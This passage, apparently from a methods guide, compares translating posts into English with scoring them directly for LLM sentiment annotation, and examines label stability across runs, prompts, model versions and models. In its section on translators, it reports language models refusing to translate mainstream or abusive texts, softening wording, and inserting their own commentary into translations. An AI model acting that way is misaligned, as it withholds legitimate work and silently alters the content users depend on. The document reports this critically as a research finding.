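In the Setswana test by Abdulmumin and colleagues, GPT-5 at its best matched the majority label on about 62% of tweets. Translating first would beat that accuracy if t were above 0.72 (0.47/0.65), and would beat a direct accuracy of 0.76 if t were above 0.94 (0.61/0.65). The next table repeats the calculation for models that are better or worse at English.

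| Accuracy on English texts | t needed to beat direct accuracy of 0.62 | t needed to beat direct accuracy of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | Impossible |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The formula also gives the share of texts whose sentiment a translator can change before translation becomes the worse choice. For a model with 80% accuracy in English, that share is the gap between its accuracy in English and its accuracy on the untranslated texts, divided by 0.65. The gap is therefore useful to know, but it is hard to measure because sentiment datasets in different languages rarely match. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) uses English and South Slavic test sets that follow the same method. Without worked examples, language models scored only 2 to 7 macro-F1 points lower on sentiment in the South Slavic languages than in English.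 The drop was small even for Llama 3.3, although none of the eight languages Meta lists as supported is South Slavic. If we treat these points as accuracy, a translator could change the sentiment of only 3 to 11% of texts before direct scoring became the better choice.

Translation can introduce more errors and still match direct scoring in languages where direct scoring is poor. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 had an F1 of about 84 in English and 67 in low-resource languages. By the same reasoning, a translator could change the sentiment of a quarter of the texts in those languages, and scoring the translations would still work as well as scoring the originals.

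These figures make translation look slightly better than it is, because they assume that a model labels translated English as well as ordinary English. Nasuto and colleagues found that labelling was worse on translated tweets even when people had rated the translations good, though they used a small model to translate.

### How often translation changes the sentiment

The first careful measurements used Arabic. *Sentiment after Translation* (Salameh, Mohammad and Kiritchenko, 2015) compared the sentiment labels of Arabic social media posts with those of their human and machine translations into English. People found it significantly harder to recover the sentiment from the translations. Automatic sentiment programs were less affected, and their results on the translations were competitive with those of an Arabic system on the originals. A longer paper, *How Translation Alters Sentiment* (Mohammad,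 Salameh and Kiritchenko, 2015), also tested translating English sentiment word lists and labelled texts into Arabic to improve an Arabic system. Both papers used translation systems that are now obsolete, so the losses they measured are probably larger than a researcher would see today.

Any measurement of t has to account for coders disagreeing even when they read the same text. If Arabic speakers label the originals and English speakers label the translations, some of their labels will differ for reasons unrelated to translation. Two Hausa coders in the AfriSenti collection gave the same label to about 77% of tweets, so a perfect translation of those tweets would also produce a match of only about 77%. If a team found a match of 70%, translation would account for only about 7 of the 30 points of mismatch.

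No recent study reports how well sentiment survives translation across many languages. The closest evidence is on meaning in general. For *M-GATE*, a team at the language-services company RWS had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three models from different companies compared the returned English with the original and rated how much of the meaning survived, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Averaged over all models, Portuguese scored 0.89, German 0.88 and French 0.87. Guarani, spoken mainly in Paraguay, scored 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29.

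A language's score had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. Between German, with about 6% of the crawl, and Fijian, with 0.0001%, the score falls by roughly 0.12 for each tenfold drop in share. Translation is therefore weakest in the languages where direct scoring is weakest, which limits its use as a remedy.

A score of 0.29 does not mean that t is 0.29, because the round trip includes a translation out of English, which translate-then-score does not need and which is probably the harder half for a model trained on little Fijian text. The team also reported scores for a deliberately hard subset of the sentences. A clumsy translation can also lose much of the meaning but keep the sentiment. For example, "food very bad, waiter go away" is still clearly a complaint. The ranking of languages is probably a better guide to t than the scores.

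Some languages do much better than their web share would predict. Maltese scored about 0.74, although it makes up only 0.003% of the crawl. *M-GATE* suggests that professionally translated documents and long-term public investment explain this, since Maltese is an official language of the European Union. Before ruling out translation for a small language, a researcher could check whether it has a large body of official translations.

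Newer models also lose less in translation. The average score for the ten least-resourced languages rose from 0.33 among the earliest models tested to 0.51 among recent ones, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. Scores were higher in all 27 comparisons when models could reason before translating, but by only 0.05 on average. More expensive models generally translated better (rank correlation between score and cost: 0.71), so a model cheap enough to translate a million posts may fall well short of the best results.

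### What gets lost

In the *M-GATE* test, the models lost the most meaning on sentences with implicit content (average score 0.62) and on those that tested discourse pragmatics, the way context shapes what a speaker means (0.63). Ordinary control sentences scored 0.79. The models usually preserved vocabulary and grammar. The loss of implied meaning is a problem for sentiment scoring because people often express attitudes indirectly.

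Translation can lose irony. The German "Na toll" is usually a sarcastic reaction to bad news, so translating it as "Great!" turns a complaint into praise. Idioms can cause the opposite error. Translated literally, the Twi slang for "stop" becomes "stop fooling", which makes a friendly tweet look hostile. Translation can also erase differences in politeness. A German writer who switches from the formal *Sie* to the familiar *du* with a stranger may be showing contempt, but both words become "you" in English.

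Informal spelling also causes translation errors. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026) corrected Google's translations of comments from a Luxembourgish news site by hand, and had to fix mistakes caused by widely varying spelling and missing capital letters. They kept capitals that writers had used for emphasis, which can convey feeling.

### Translators that soften, add or refuse

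Older translation programs produce output for any input, even if the result is nearly gibberish. Language models may instead rewrite a text or refuse to translate it. *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, a post by the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, describes trying such models on news articles. Some models refused to translate mainstream articles. Others changed the tone, for example by expanding "Bidenomics" to "President Biden's economic policies", which makes an attack sound neutral. A few added their own comments inside the translation, such as a sentence calling a Russian government statement false. A sentiment model would treat that sentence as part of the source and might label a neutral report negative. The post is undated and does not report how often any of this happened, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not that it is common.

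*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, provides firmer evidence on refusals, though it covers toxic language rather than sentiment. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained to avoid harmful output, refused to translate some of the abusive posts in the test data. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on translation examples, its refusal rate fell in every language. It translated every post in a sample of refused posts that people checked. However, using the fine-tuned model improved the detection of toxic posts in only 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with a lot of web text.

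Refusals can distort an average more than ordinary mistakes do, because most of the posts a model refuses are negative. In the earlier example of 1,000 Hausa tweets, 520 are positive, 300 neutral and 180 negative, so the average is +0.34. If a translator refuses 50 of the negative tweets and the researcher drops them, the average becomes (520 − 130) / 950, or +0.41, even if every remaining label is correct. The script should count refusals and keep them in the table. A researcher can label the refused texts by hand or send the originals directly to the labelling model.

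### Results with and without translation

Burns and Kelsey (2025) tested this choice for sentiment in *Comparison of commercial decoder-only large language models for multilingual sentiment analysis*. They compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with older methods, using 1,000 short texts in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, with English versions from Google Translate. The commercial models were the most accurate of all the methods when they worked on the original texts, in every language except French, where an older kind of neural network did best. Of the three commercial models, ChatGPT was the most accurate in four languages and Claude in two.

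This supports direct scoring, but only for languages with plenty of text online, since all six languages other than English are among the best represented on the web. The result also compares the commercial models with other methods, so it does not show how many points a given model gains or loses from translation. In an earlier test of emotion recognition, *MERBench* (2024), Llama 2 did better on Chinese texts after ChatGPT had translated them into English. Llama 2 was a weaker model trained mostly on English, so the two findings are compatible.

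The other direct comparisons concern related tasks.

#### Luxembourgish comments

Luxembourgish has about 400,000 speakers and is closely related to German. Milano and colleagues split 300 comments into 1,524 sentences and labelled each one as "none" or as expressing one of five beliefs about language, such as the idea that Luxembourgish is dying out or that foreigners should learn it. The two expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.66 before settling their disagreements. The models received detailed English instructions with examples, and either the original comments or Google translations into German, French or English. The table gives macro-F1.

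| Model | Luxembourgish original | German | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.478 | 0.469 | 0.474 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.392 |
| Magistral Small | 0.351 | 0.381 | 0.406 | 0.346 |

Translating Luxembourgish texts into English improved GPT-5's results by 4.5 points but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by about 3. The two other models did best with French translations. German, the closest relative of Luxembourgish, was never the best choice, so a researcher cannot pick the target language by similarity alone.

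The researchers corrected the translations of about 700 sentences by hand and left the rest nearly as Google had produced them, fixing only wrong names of countries and languages. On the largely uncorrected set, GPT-5's weighted F1 rose from 0.797 on the originals to 0.829 on the English versions. On the corrected set, the rise was only from 0.780 to 0.783. The two sets contain different sentences, so the comparison does not prove that the corrections did harm, but it gives no evidence that translation errors were holding the models back or that careful translation would make the approach worthwhile. Milano and colleagues recommend keeping the original text. The task is much harder than sentiment annotation, as the low scores show, and it depends on local debates that an English version may not convey.

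#### Matching claims

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, had seven open models decide whether a social media post matched a claim that fact-checkers had already examined. The models saw either the original texts, in 20 languages, or Google's English translations. The table covers pairs in which the post and the claim are in the same language. Its last two columns give the change in macro-F1 from using translations. The first of these is an average over four prompts, and the second compares the best prompt for the originals with the best prompt for the translations.

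| Model | Languages officially supported | Average change | Change with best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | +9.9 | +5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | +6.0 | +2.4 |
| Mistral v3 7B | 1 | +5.1 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29 | +2.7 | +0.3 |
| Mistral Large | 11 | +1.8 | −0.8 |
| Command R+ | 23 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Translation tended to help most when a model's developer supported few languages. The researchers single out Command R+, which Cohere trained on 23 languages, as a model that did better with the original texts, but this was true only with its best prompt, where translation lowered its score from 83.2 to 81.9. Translation raised its score with each of the other three prompts.

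Most models gained less from translation when they had a good prompt. The highest score on the original texts (83.2) was slightly above the highest on the translations (82.0). A researcher who can use labelled data to choose a prompt may therefore gain little from translating, while one who has to guess at a prompt could gain several points. Matching claims depends more on facts than on tone, so translation probably harms it less than it would harm sentiment annotation.

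Vykopal and colleagues also tried the fourth arrangement, telling the model to translate the texts itself before deciding. Mistral Large scored 82.0 with this prompt, against 79.4 with step-by-step reasoning alone, but Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 80.7 to 67.0. The approach avoids a separate translation step, but it is risky with small models.

#### Toxic posts

*Translate, then Detect* compared small classifiers that read the original posts with English classifiers that read translations. When nobody had trained a classifier on similar posts in the language, the best translation pipeline beat the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages. Where such a classifier existed, translation won in 3 of 7. However, with the classifiers held fixed, the advantage of translation grew with the amount of web text in a language and with the quality of the translations.

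Llama 3.1 8B then judged the posts itself. Averaged over all languages, it was only slightly more accurate on translations than on originals, but it did better on translations in 6 of the 7 languages with the least web text. Translation therefore helped most in poorly resourced languages here, whereas in the previous comparison it helped most in well-resourced ones.

The break-even formula can explain both results. Both t and direct accuracy fall as the amount of web text in a language decreases, and the better method is the one that declines more slowly. The fixed multilingual classifier was probably mediocre in most languages, so translating first helped more when the translations were better. Llama's ability to judge posts directly seems to have fallen faster than its ability to translate them. The datasets also came from different sources and defined toxicity differently, so the result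 for any single language is uncertain.

Llama's labels improved when it first translated the posts into English itself, even though a model that can translate a Tamil post might be expected to label it just as well directly. A likely reason is that translation is one of the few tasks with training examples in many languages, while examples of judging a post's tone are mostly in English.

### The language of the instruction

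A researcher who does not translate the text still has to choose a language for the instruction, and the evidence for matching it to the text is weak. In *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills*, Nemkova, Ubani and Albert (2025) had models identify references to human rights violations in 1,000 Telegram posts, 966 in Russian and 34 in Ukrainian. They conclude that Russian prompts consistently improved performance, but their scores for the two strongest models do not support this.

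| Model and prompt | F1 with English instruction | F1 with Russian instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The differences are at most 0.02 and go in both directions. The very small LLaMA 3.2 1B did poorly in both languages. For instance, when given examples and an English instruction, it flagged nearly every post and was right only 53% of the time.

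Smaller models can be much more sensitive to the language of the prompt. In *How and Where to Translate?*, Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had five open models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters identify what users of a dialogue system wanted in 6,000 French and 6,000 Hindi messages. They left the messages untranslated and translated the opening task description, the rules, the list of possible answers, or all three from English into the user's language.

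- Llama 3.1 8B did worse with every translated part in both languages. With everything in French, its accuracy fell by 32% of its original value.
- Mistral Nemo lost 33% with everything in Hindi, from an accuracy of 0.45 to about 0.30.
- Qwen2.5 7B gained 5 to 7% when the rules were in the user's language but lost about 13% when the list of answers was.
- BLOOMZ 7B, which its developers trained for many languages, gained 13% with everything in French.

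Translating the list of answers into Hindi made all five models perform worse. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model copied the wording from the list exactly, and copying Hindi seems to have been harder for these models than copying English. Sentiment labels avoid most of this difficulty because a digit is the same in every language and "positive" is a common English word.

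English instructions also make the output easier to process. In *M-GATE*, more answers were unusable when the grammar questions were written in the language of the sentence but the answer had to be an English yes or no. So for most projects, an English instruction with English or numeric labels is the safer default.

The best instruction language may still vary with the task. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) translated the instruction, context, examples and output separately in 35 languages. They tested question answering, inference between sentences, finding names and summarising, but not sentiment. They found that the effect of translation depended on how similar a language was to English, how good the translations were and how much of the language the model had seen in pretraining.

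Worked examples should probably be in the same language as the texts being scored. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that examples in the target language helped substantially with sentiment, although the models in that study were writing training texts for a classifier, not labelling tweets. Translated English examples would also leave out local slang.

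### Choosing by language and by model

For Spanish, Japanese and other languages with a lot of web text, a strong commercial model should score the original. Such models label these languages almost as well as English, so translation can improve the scores very little, and it may lose irony or politeness. The same goes for the South Slavic languages, and probably for Albanian and Nepali, where recent models already label fairly well. Translation would have to preserve the sentiment of about nine in ten texts, or more, to match the accuracy of scoring the original.

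Translation has a real chance of helping in Setswana, and probably in other languages where direct scoring has been much less accurate than human coders. If a model labels 62% of the original texts correctly and would label 80% of English tweets correctly, translation could change the sentiment of more than a quarter of the texts before it did worse than direct scoring. Whether current translators make fewer changes than that with African tweets is unknown. Models have improved at both translating and labelling since GPT-5, so it is hard to guess which approach has gained more.

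For languages such as Fijian or Guarani, translation might be more accurate than direct scoring but still too inaccurate to be useful. If t were 0.5, the formula would give an accuracy of 0.475, compared with 0.33 for random guessing among three equally common labels. In that case, a researcher would do better to pay native speakers to label a smaller sample.

Whether translation helps depends as much on the model as on the language. It often helps a small open model that runs on a university's own computers, or one whose developer supports few languages, especially if a stronger system does the translating. A researcher with a good English-only classifier must translate the text to use it. For abusive or political posts, a dedicated translation system is safer than a chatbot because it is less likely to refuse or soften the wording.

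A pilot test can settle the question for a given project. Native speakers label a random sample of the original texts, and the researcher runs both approaches on it. The comparison depends only on the texts that exactly one approach scores correctly. Suppose there are 60 of these in a sample of 300, with translation right on 36 and direct scoring right on 24. Translation is ahead by 4 percentage points, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time if the two approaches were equally good. With the same proportions, the sample would need roughly 500 texts for the difference to be statistically significant. If a pilot of that size shows no clear winner, direct scoring is the better choice because it costs less and the researcher doesn't have to check for translation errors.

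## Do different models, prompts and repeated runs give the same labels?

A pilot test that compares translation with direct scoring uses one model, one prompt wording and one run. If a colleague repeated it with another wording, or after the company had updated the model, some labels would change, and perhaps also which method did better. How much the labels change is a question of reliability, which researchers can measure without human labels. However, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations test only a single model or configuration.

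### The same model, run again

*Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model ratings of 100 English sentences, 25 each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. In June 2024, 33 researchers from 18 European countries, most of them with doctorates, rated every sentence on scales from 1 to 5. Seven models rated the same sentences on the same scales. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini), and the other three were Mixtral 8×7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. An eighth variant used GPT-4o with a longer prompt that told it to play two raters and a judge. Each variant rated the sentences on three consecutive evenings in August.

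The team compared the evenings using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between sentences rather than between runs. It is 1 if every run gives the same ratings. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha among the human coders and among the models.

| Dimension | Alpha, human coders | Alpha, models | ICC between runs, lowest and highest variant |
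|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.990 to 1.000 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.966 to 0.996 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.412 to 0.997 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.065 to 0.837 |

The sentiment ratings hardly changed from one evening to the next, and Rathje and colleagues found similar stability for GPT-4 Turbo on African tweets a day apart. For sarcasm, GPT-4 had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.299, and Gemini's was below zero. These low values overstate the inconsistency of some models. Llama rated nearly every sentence in the sarcasm set 4, and when ratings barely differ between sentences, a few changed ratings make up much of the variation and lower the ICC.

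The sentiment result also looks better than it should because many of the sentences were easy, such as one that begins "I hate everything about this product". Real posts are often less clear, so the way a model arrives at its label matters more. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, explain that even the same prompt at the same settings can produce slightly different probabilities. The software spreads the calculation over many processors and rounds the numbers as it goes, and small differences in rounding can grow as the calculation continues.

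Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two business plans was better. The probability it gave to plan A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range was about as wide at the model's least random setting. Since the probability never fell below one half, software that always takes the most likely answer would have returned "A" every time. Labels change between runs when the top two are almost equally likely, for example when a model gives a tweet 0.48 for neutral and 0.47 for negative. Labels for grumbling, half-ironic posts will therefore be less repeatable than labels for product reviews, even with the same model.

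### The same question in other words

Barrie and colleagues built a procedure, the prompt stability score, to measure how much the labels depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

1. The researcher writes a prompt and draws a sample of texts.
2. The model labels the sample repeatedly with this prompt (30 times in their tests). Krippendorff's alpha, with each run treated as a coder, gives the stability within the prompt.
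3. A separate paraphrasing program rewrites the prompt in ten ways, and the model labels the sample with each version. Alpha across the ten sets of labels gives the stability between prompts. The instruction on the form of the answer stays the same.
4. The researcher repeats the third step with looser and looser paraphrases (25 levels in their tests).

The close paraphrases matter most because they resemble what another researcher might have written. The loosest can be nearly gibberish, and a low score on those mainly reflects a bad prompt. Barrie and colleagues suggest a score of 0.8 as a rough benchmark, which is also used for human coders.

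They applied the procedure to twelve English labelling tasks, mostly with GPT-3.5. Repeating one prompt gave high agreement on most tasks, but fairly mild rewording made stability fall quickly below 0.8 or vary widely on seven of the twelve. Those seven included the two tasks closest to sentiment annotation, which asked for the tone of *New York Times* articles (positive, negative or neutral), once with all the articles and once with only the shorter ones. High agreement across repeated runs therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels would stay the same if a colleague reworded the prompt.

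Unstable labels can have a trivial cause. On one task, sorting survey answers by the political issue they named, stability rose sharply once the team discarded model outputs that were not in the required format. GPT-4o was also much more stable than a small DeepSeek model on a test with party manifestos, so the GPT-3.5 results probably overstate the instability of current models. The whole exercise cost about $158, and a random 2% of the texts was enough to recover the basic pattern for most datasets.

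Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, found wide disagreement between prompts with somewhat newer models. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational, and had GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B sort 500 English questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.808 and Llama's from 0.392 to 0.756. Any two prompts gave GPT-4o mini the same label on only 71% of the questions on average. Both models ran at the least random setting, so nearly all of this variation came from the wording. One person wrote all 20 prompts, and prompts from a group of researchers might have produced a wider spread.

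Liu's other task was to rate 1,200 statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Pairs of prompts agreed exactly on 46 to 71% of the statements, which is no better than on the questions. Agreement looked much better on a score that gives partial credit for neighbouring labels, which Liu attributes to the models' factual knowledge. Partial credit could also make agreement look better on a seven-point sentiment scale, so a stability study should report exact agreement as well.

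Camuffo and colleagues compared different kinds of rewording, again with the pair of business plans. Replacing words with synonyms shifted the results by about 3 percentage points, which was not significant, while rearranging the clauses shifted them by 8 to 28 points relative to the other versions. Telling the model to judge as an environmental activist instead of an investor shifted them by 69 points, but this arguably changes the question. The nearest equivalent in sentiment annotation is asking for the writer's attitude towards a minister instead of the writer's feeling. If the prompt doesn't specify which to label, the labels may seem unstable because the model is answering two different questions.

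### New versions of the same model

Companies decide when to update and retire their models. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a commercial model may change without notice, and that an older version can be difficult to recover even if the researcher recorded the version and the prompt.

The evidence on unannounced changes to models is old but fairly reassuring. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) tested GPT-4 on the same 14 labelling tasks in April and November 2023, and found that accuracy rose by 0.007 and F1 by 0.022. Similar accuracy does not mean the same labels, however, because a model that is right on 80% of texts both times could change up to 40% of its labels if it gets different texts wrong.

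Switching to a model with a new name is riskier. On the 25 sentiment sentences that Bojić and colleagues used, the average rating was 3.35 for GPT-3.5, 3.25 for GPT-4 and 3.16 for GPT-4o, compared with a human average of 3.19. A researcher who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o while tracking public mood could have recorded a fall of about 0.19 points with no change in the texts. In the business-plan test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose plan A 15% of the time, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, chose it about 80% of the time.

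*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) argues that researchers should ask whether they could reproduce their labels once the original model is gone. This is easier with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because researchers can keep a copy. With a commercial model, researchers can score a sample of the same texts with both the old and new versions before the old one disappears, so that they don't mistake a difference between the versions for a trend in sentiment.

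### Different models

Bojić and colleagues found that models agreed with each other as well as people did on sentiment, and better than people did on emotional intensity and political leaning. The models' agreement scores (alphas) may be slightly too high, because they may count repeated runs of one model, which barely differ, as separate raters. The study's comparisons of average ratings do this, counting eight model variants, each run on three evenings, as 24 raters.

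The team also found no significant difference between the average sentiment ratings of people (3.19) and models (3.22). This is weak evidence that the two groups agreed, because their averages could match even if they disagreed on every sentence. People rated emotional intensity higher than the models did (3.44 against 3.19), though GPT-4 averaged 3.43. The models differed most on sarcasm, where GPT-4 averaged 4.36 and Gemini 3.19.

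Agreement can be much lower when a task leaves more to judgement. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* reports that three leading models agreed as little as 57% of the time when they used the same written criteria to rate how far AI could affect work tasks. Their average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. Camuffo and colleagues had six models each choose between two business plans 20 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose plan A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose plan B 85% of the time.

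Camuffo and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.026 between the models. As they partly acknowledge, this statistic suits their data badly because every model judged the same pair of plans repeatedly. The shares are better evidence, and they show that a study relying on a single model could have reached either conclusion about the plans.

### How much comes from the model, the prompt and the run

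Camuffo and colleagues describe five sources of variation in labels: an unclear definition of what to measure, the wording and layout of the prompt, the tendencies of particular models, how a script extracts the label from the answer, and how the researcher combines several labels. They propose varying models, prompts and runs together on the same texts, as one would with human coders, and then averaging the labels or taking a vote.

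A small calculation shows why it matters what a researcher varies. Suppose a post's sentiment score, from −1 to +1, has a variance of 0.04 between models, 0.03 between prompts and 0.02 between runs. These numbers are invented. If M models each label the post with the same P prompts, S times per prompt, the variance of the average is

0.04/M + 0.03/P + 0.02/(M × P × S)

| Models | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Requests per post | Variance of the average |
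|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 0.027 |

Running one prompt twenty times removes little of the variance, while spreading the twenty requests over two models and five prompts removes 70% of it. The formula leaves out the effects of combinations, such as a wording that works well with one model and badly with another. For clear sentiment, the part of the variance due to repeated runs is probably even smaller than in this example, so repeating a prompt is the least useful way to spend money.

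Camuffo and colleagues recommend using three to five prompts, 20 runs and two models to produce a single label, or 120 to 200 requests per text. This is impractical for a million posts but feasible for a few hundred, and a researcher can use the results to decide how many prompts and models the full collection needs.

### Do labels agree less in languages with less training data?

For sentiment, the best evidence is from Bengali. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 58,000 Bengali comments from six social media platforms for *MultiSoc-4D* and had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all label the same fifth of them. The models' agreement on sentiment, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.56. All four agreed on 70% of the comments in the neutral class, but only 34% in the positive class and 10% in the negative class.

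The Bengali figure of 0.56 is not directly comparable with the alpha of 0.95 in English, because real comments are harder than invented sentences and the two studies used different scales and statistics. Agreement also varied within the Bengali study. On a sample of 500 comments that people had also labelled, Claude labelled 173 neutral, while the other three models each labelled between 446 and 470 neutral. With totals this far apart, kappa among the four models could not exceed about 0.18, however the labels overlapped. The sample was stratified, so it may have contained more difficult comments, but the difference between 0.56 and at most 0.18 is still a reason not to quote one agreement figure for a language.

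Evidence on how rewording the prompt affects labels comes from tasks other than sentiment annotation. In *When LLMs Annotate*, Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana (2026) gave six models 750 pairs of Farsi sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their eight prompts varied the language of the instruction (English or Farsi), its length and the order of the two sentences.

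The order affected stability more than the language or length did. Agreement among the six models (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.55 to 0.69 depending on the prompt, below the 0.77 that human coders reached on a subset of the data. Kappa was 0.04 to 0.07 lower with Farsi instructions than with the matching English ones, which is another small reason to prefer English instructions.

Claude Opus 4, the most accurate model in the Farsi test, still changed its answer on 198 of the 750 pairs when the prompt changed. Its predictions conflicted with the reference labels on 97 of these pairs. The researchers read those 97 and attributed most of the conflicts to wrong or doubtful reference labels. Answers that change with the prompt can therefore help a researcher find ambiguous texts. Consistent answers were less informative, because some of the open models, such as Aya 23 and Qwen3, often gave the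 same wrong answer with all eight prompts.

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on hate speech in 5,000 Bengali (Bangla) comments. They used four prompts, ranging from a one-line request to detailed instructions with examples. OpenAI's o1 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave steady results, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral varied a great deal. Larger models were not always steadier, and the small Qwen 2.5 7B varied less than several of them. The longer prompts also contained more information, so some of the variation reflects better instructions rather than sensitivity to wording. In a cleaner test that changed only the identity the prompt assigned to the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo's results differed by 31% depending on whether the prompt described it as a journalist or as not a journalist.

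Neither study ran the same test in English, so neither can show that the instability is worse in Farsi or Bengali. *M-GATE* doesn't answer this question either, because its models and human raters only compared English sentences from before and after the round trip. The average ratings of three models correlated with those of three people about equally well for languages with much, moderate and little digital text (0.80, 0.77 and 0.78), but these figures don't measure how consistently a model labels Fijian posts.

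No study seems to have measured how often sentiment labels change when the same models get the same reworded prompts for matching posts in English and in a low-resource language. The result is hard to predict. A model trained on little Hausa text may often give two labels nearly equal probability, which would make its output less stable. But it may also default to "neutral" whenever a post contains unfamiliar words, and then its labels would be very stable and often wrong.

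### Why agreement between models does not make them right

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that a label is correct if the models make their mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using multiple-choice questions. In one collection, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

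Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors, but the models share a larger proportion of those that remain. This is probably because developers train on much of the same web text and in similar ways, though Kim and colleagues did not test training data directly. Their tasks were exam questions and ratings of job applicants, but the overlapping errors of the two models in the Albanian test suggest that models also share errors when labelling sentiment.

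Models can agree on a wrong label. Suppose the training data of three models mainly uses the Twi expression "tweaa" in its old sense, as an insult, though it is now often playful. When a friend uses it in a joking tweet, the right label is positive, but all three models answer "negative". Taking a majority vote or running each model ten times would not correct the mistake.

Now suppose that all three models mislabel the same 12 of 100 tweets in this way. On the other 88, each model makes 8 errors, independently of the other two, so each is right on 80 tweets overall. A majority vote is right on about 86 tweets, because it corrects most of the independent errors but none of the 12 shared ones. If all the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 90. Adding more models that make the same 12 errors could raise the score to 88 at most. These errors also lower the average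 sentiment by 0.24, since each of the 12 tweets counts as −1 when it should count as +1.

In the sample of 500 Bengali comments, three models agreed with each other on some comments where human coders chose a different label. The human coders labelled 184 comments positive or negative, while ChatGPT did so for 54, Gemini for 40 and Grok for 30. Even if none of these overlapped, the three models covered only 124 comments, so all three answered "neutral" on at least 60 that the human coders labelled positive or negative. A majority vote of the three would have missed at least 122 of the 184. Claude disagreed with the others, but using its labels would not have solved the problem, because it labelled 231 comments negative and the human coders only 90.

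Part of this shared error probably came from the prompt's instruction to answer "neutral" whenever the sentiment was unclear. The human coders had the same instruction but seem to have found fewer comments unclear. If the instruction is at fault, rewriting the prompt might reduce the error much more than adding a fifth model would.

Voting reduces variation between prompts or runs. When Liu combined the labels from ten prompts, agreement between these votes rose from 0.71 to about 0.95 for GPT-4o mini, and accuracy improved by roughly 9%. Some of the gain in agreement probably arises because groups of ten drawn from only 20 prompts tend to overlap. Most of the benefit came from the first few prompts. Liu also warns that voting can reinforce an error that the model makes with every wording.

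Using one model to check another has the same limit. Kim and colleagues treated a strong model's answers as correct and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because shared wrong answers counted as right. Only labels from outside the group of models can reveal these shared errors, and the coders need to know current usage, or they will make the same mistake with "tweaa" as the models.

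Sending these coders only the posts on which the models disagree, a common way to save money, can miss most of the errors. In the example of 100 tweets, the models disagree on 22, and checking those would correct 2 of the 14 errors that remain after the vote. The other 12 are among the 78 tweets with a unanimous label, so finding them requires checking a random sample of the unanimous posts as well.

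## What systematic errors do models make when they score sentiment?

When a model mistakes positive posts for negative as often as it mistakes negative posts for positive, the errors cancel out in a study's average, although the individual labels are still wrong. If it makes one of these errors more often than the other, the average shifts, and collecting more posts does not remove the shift.

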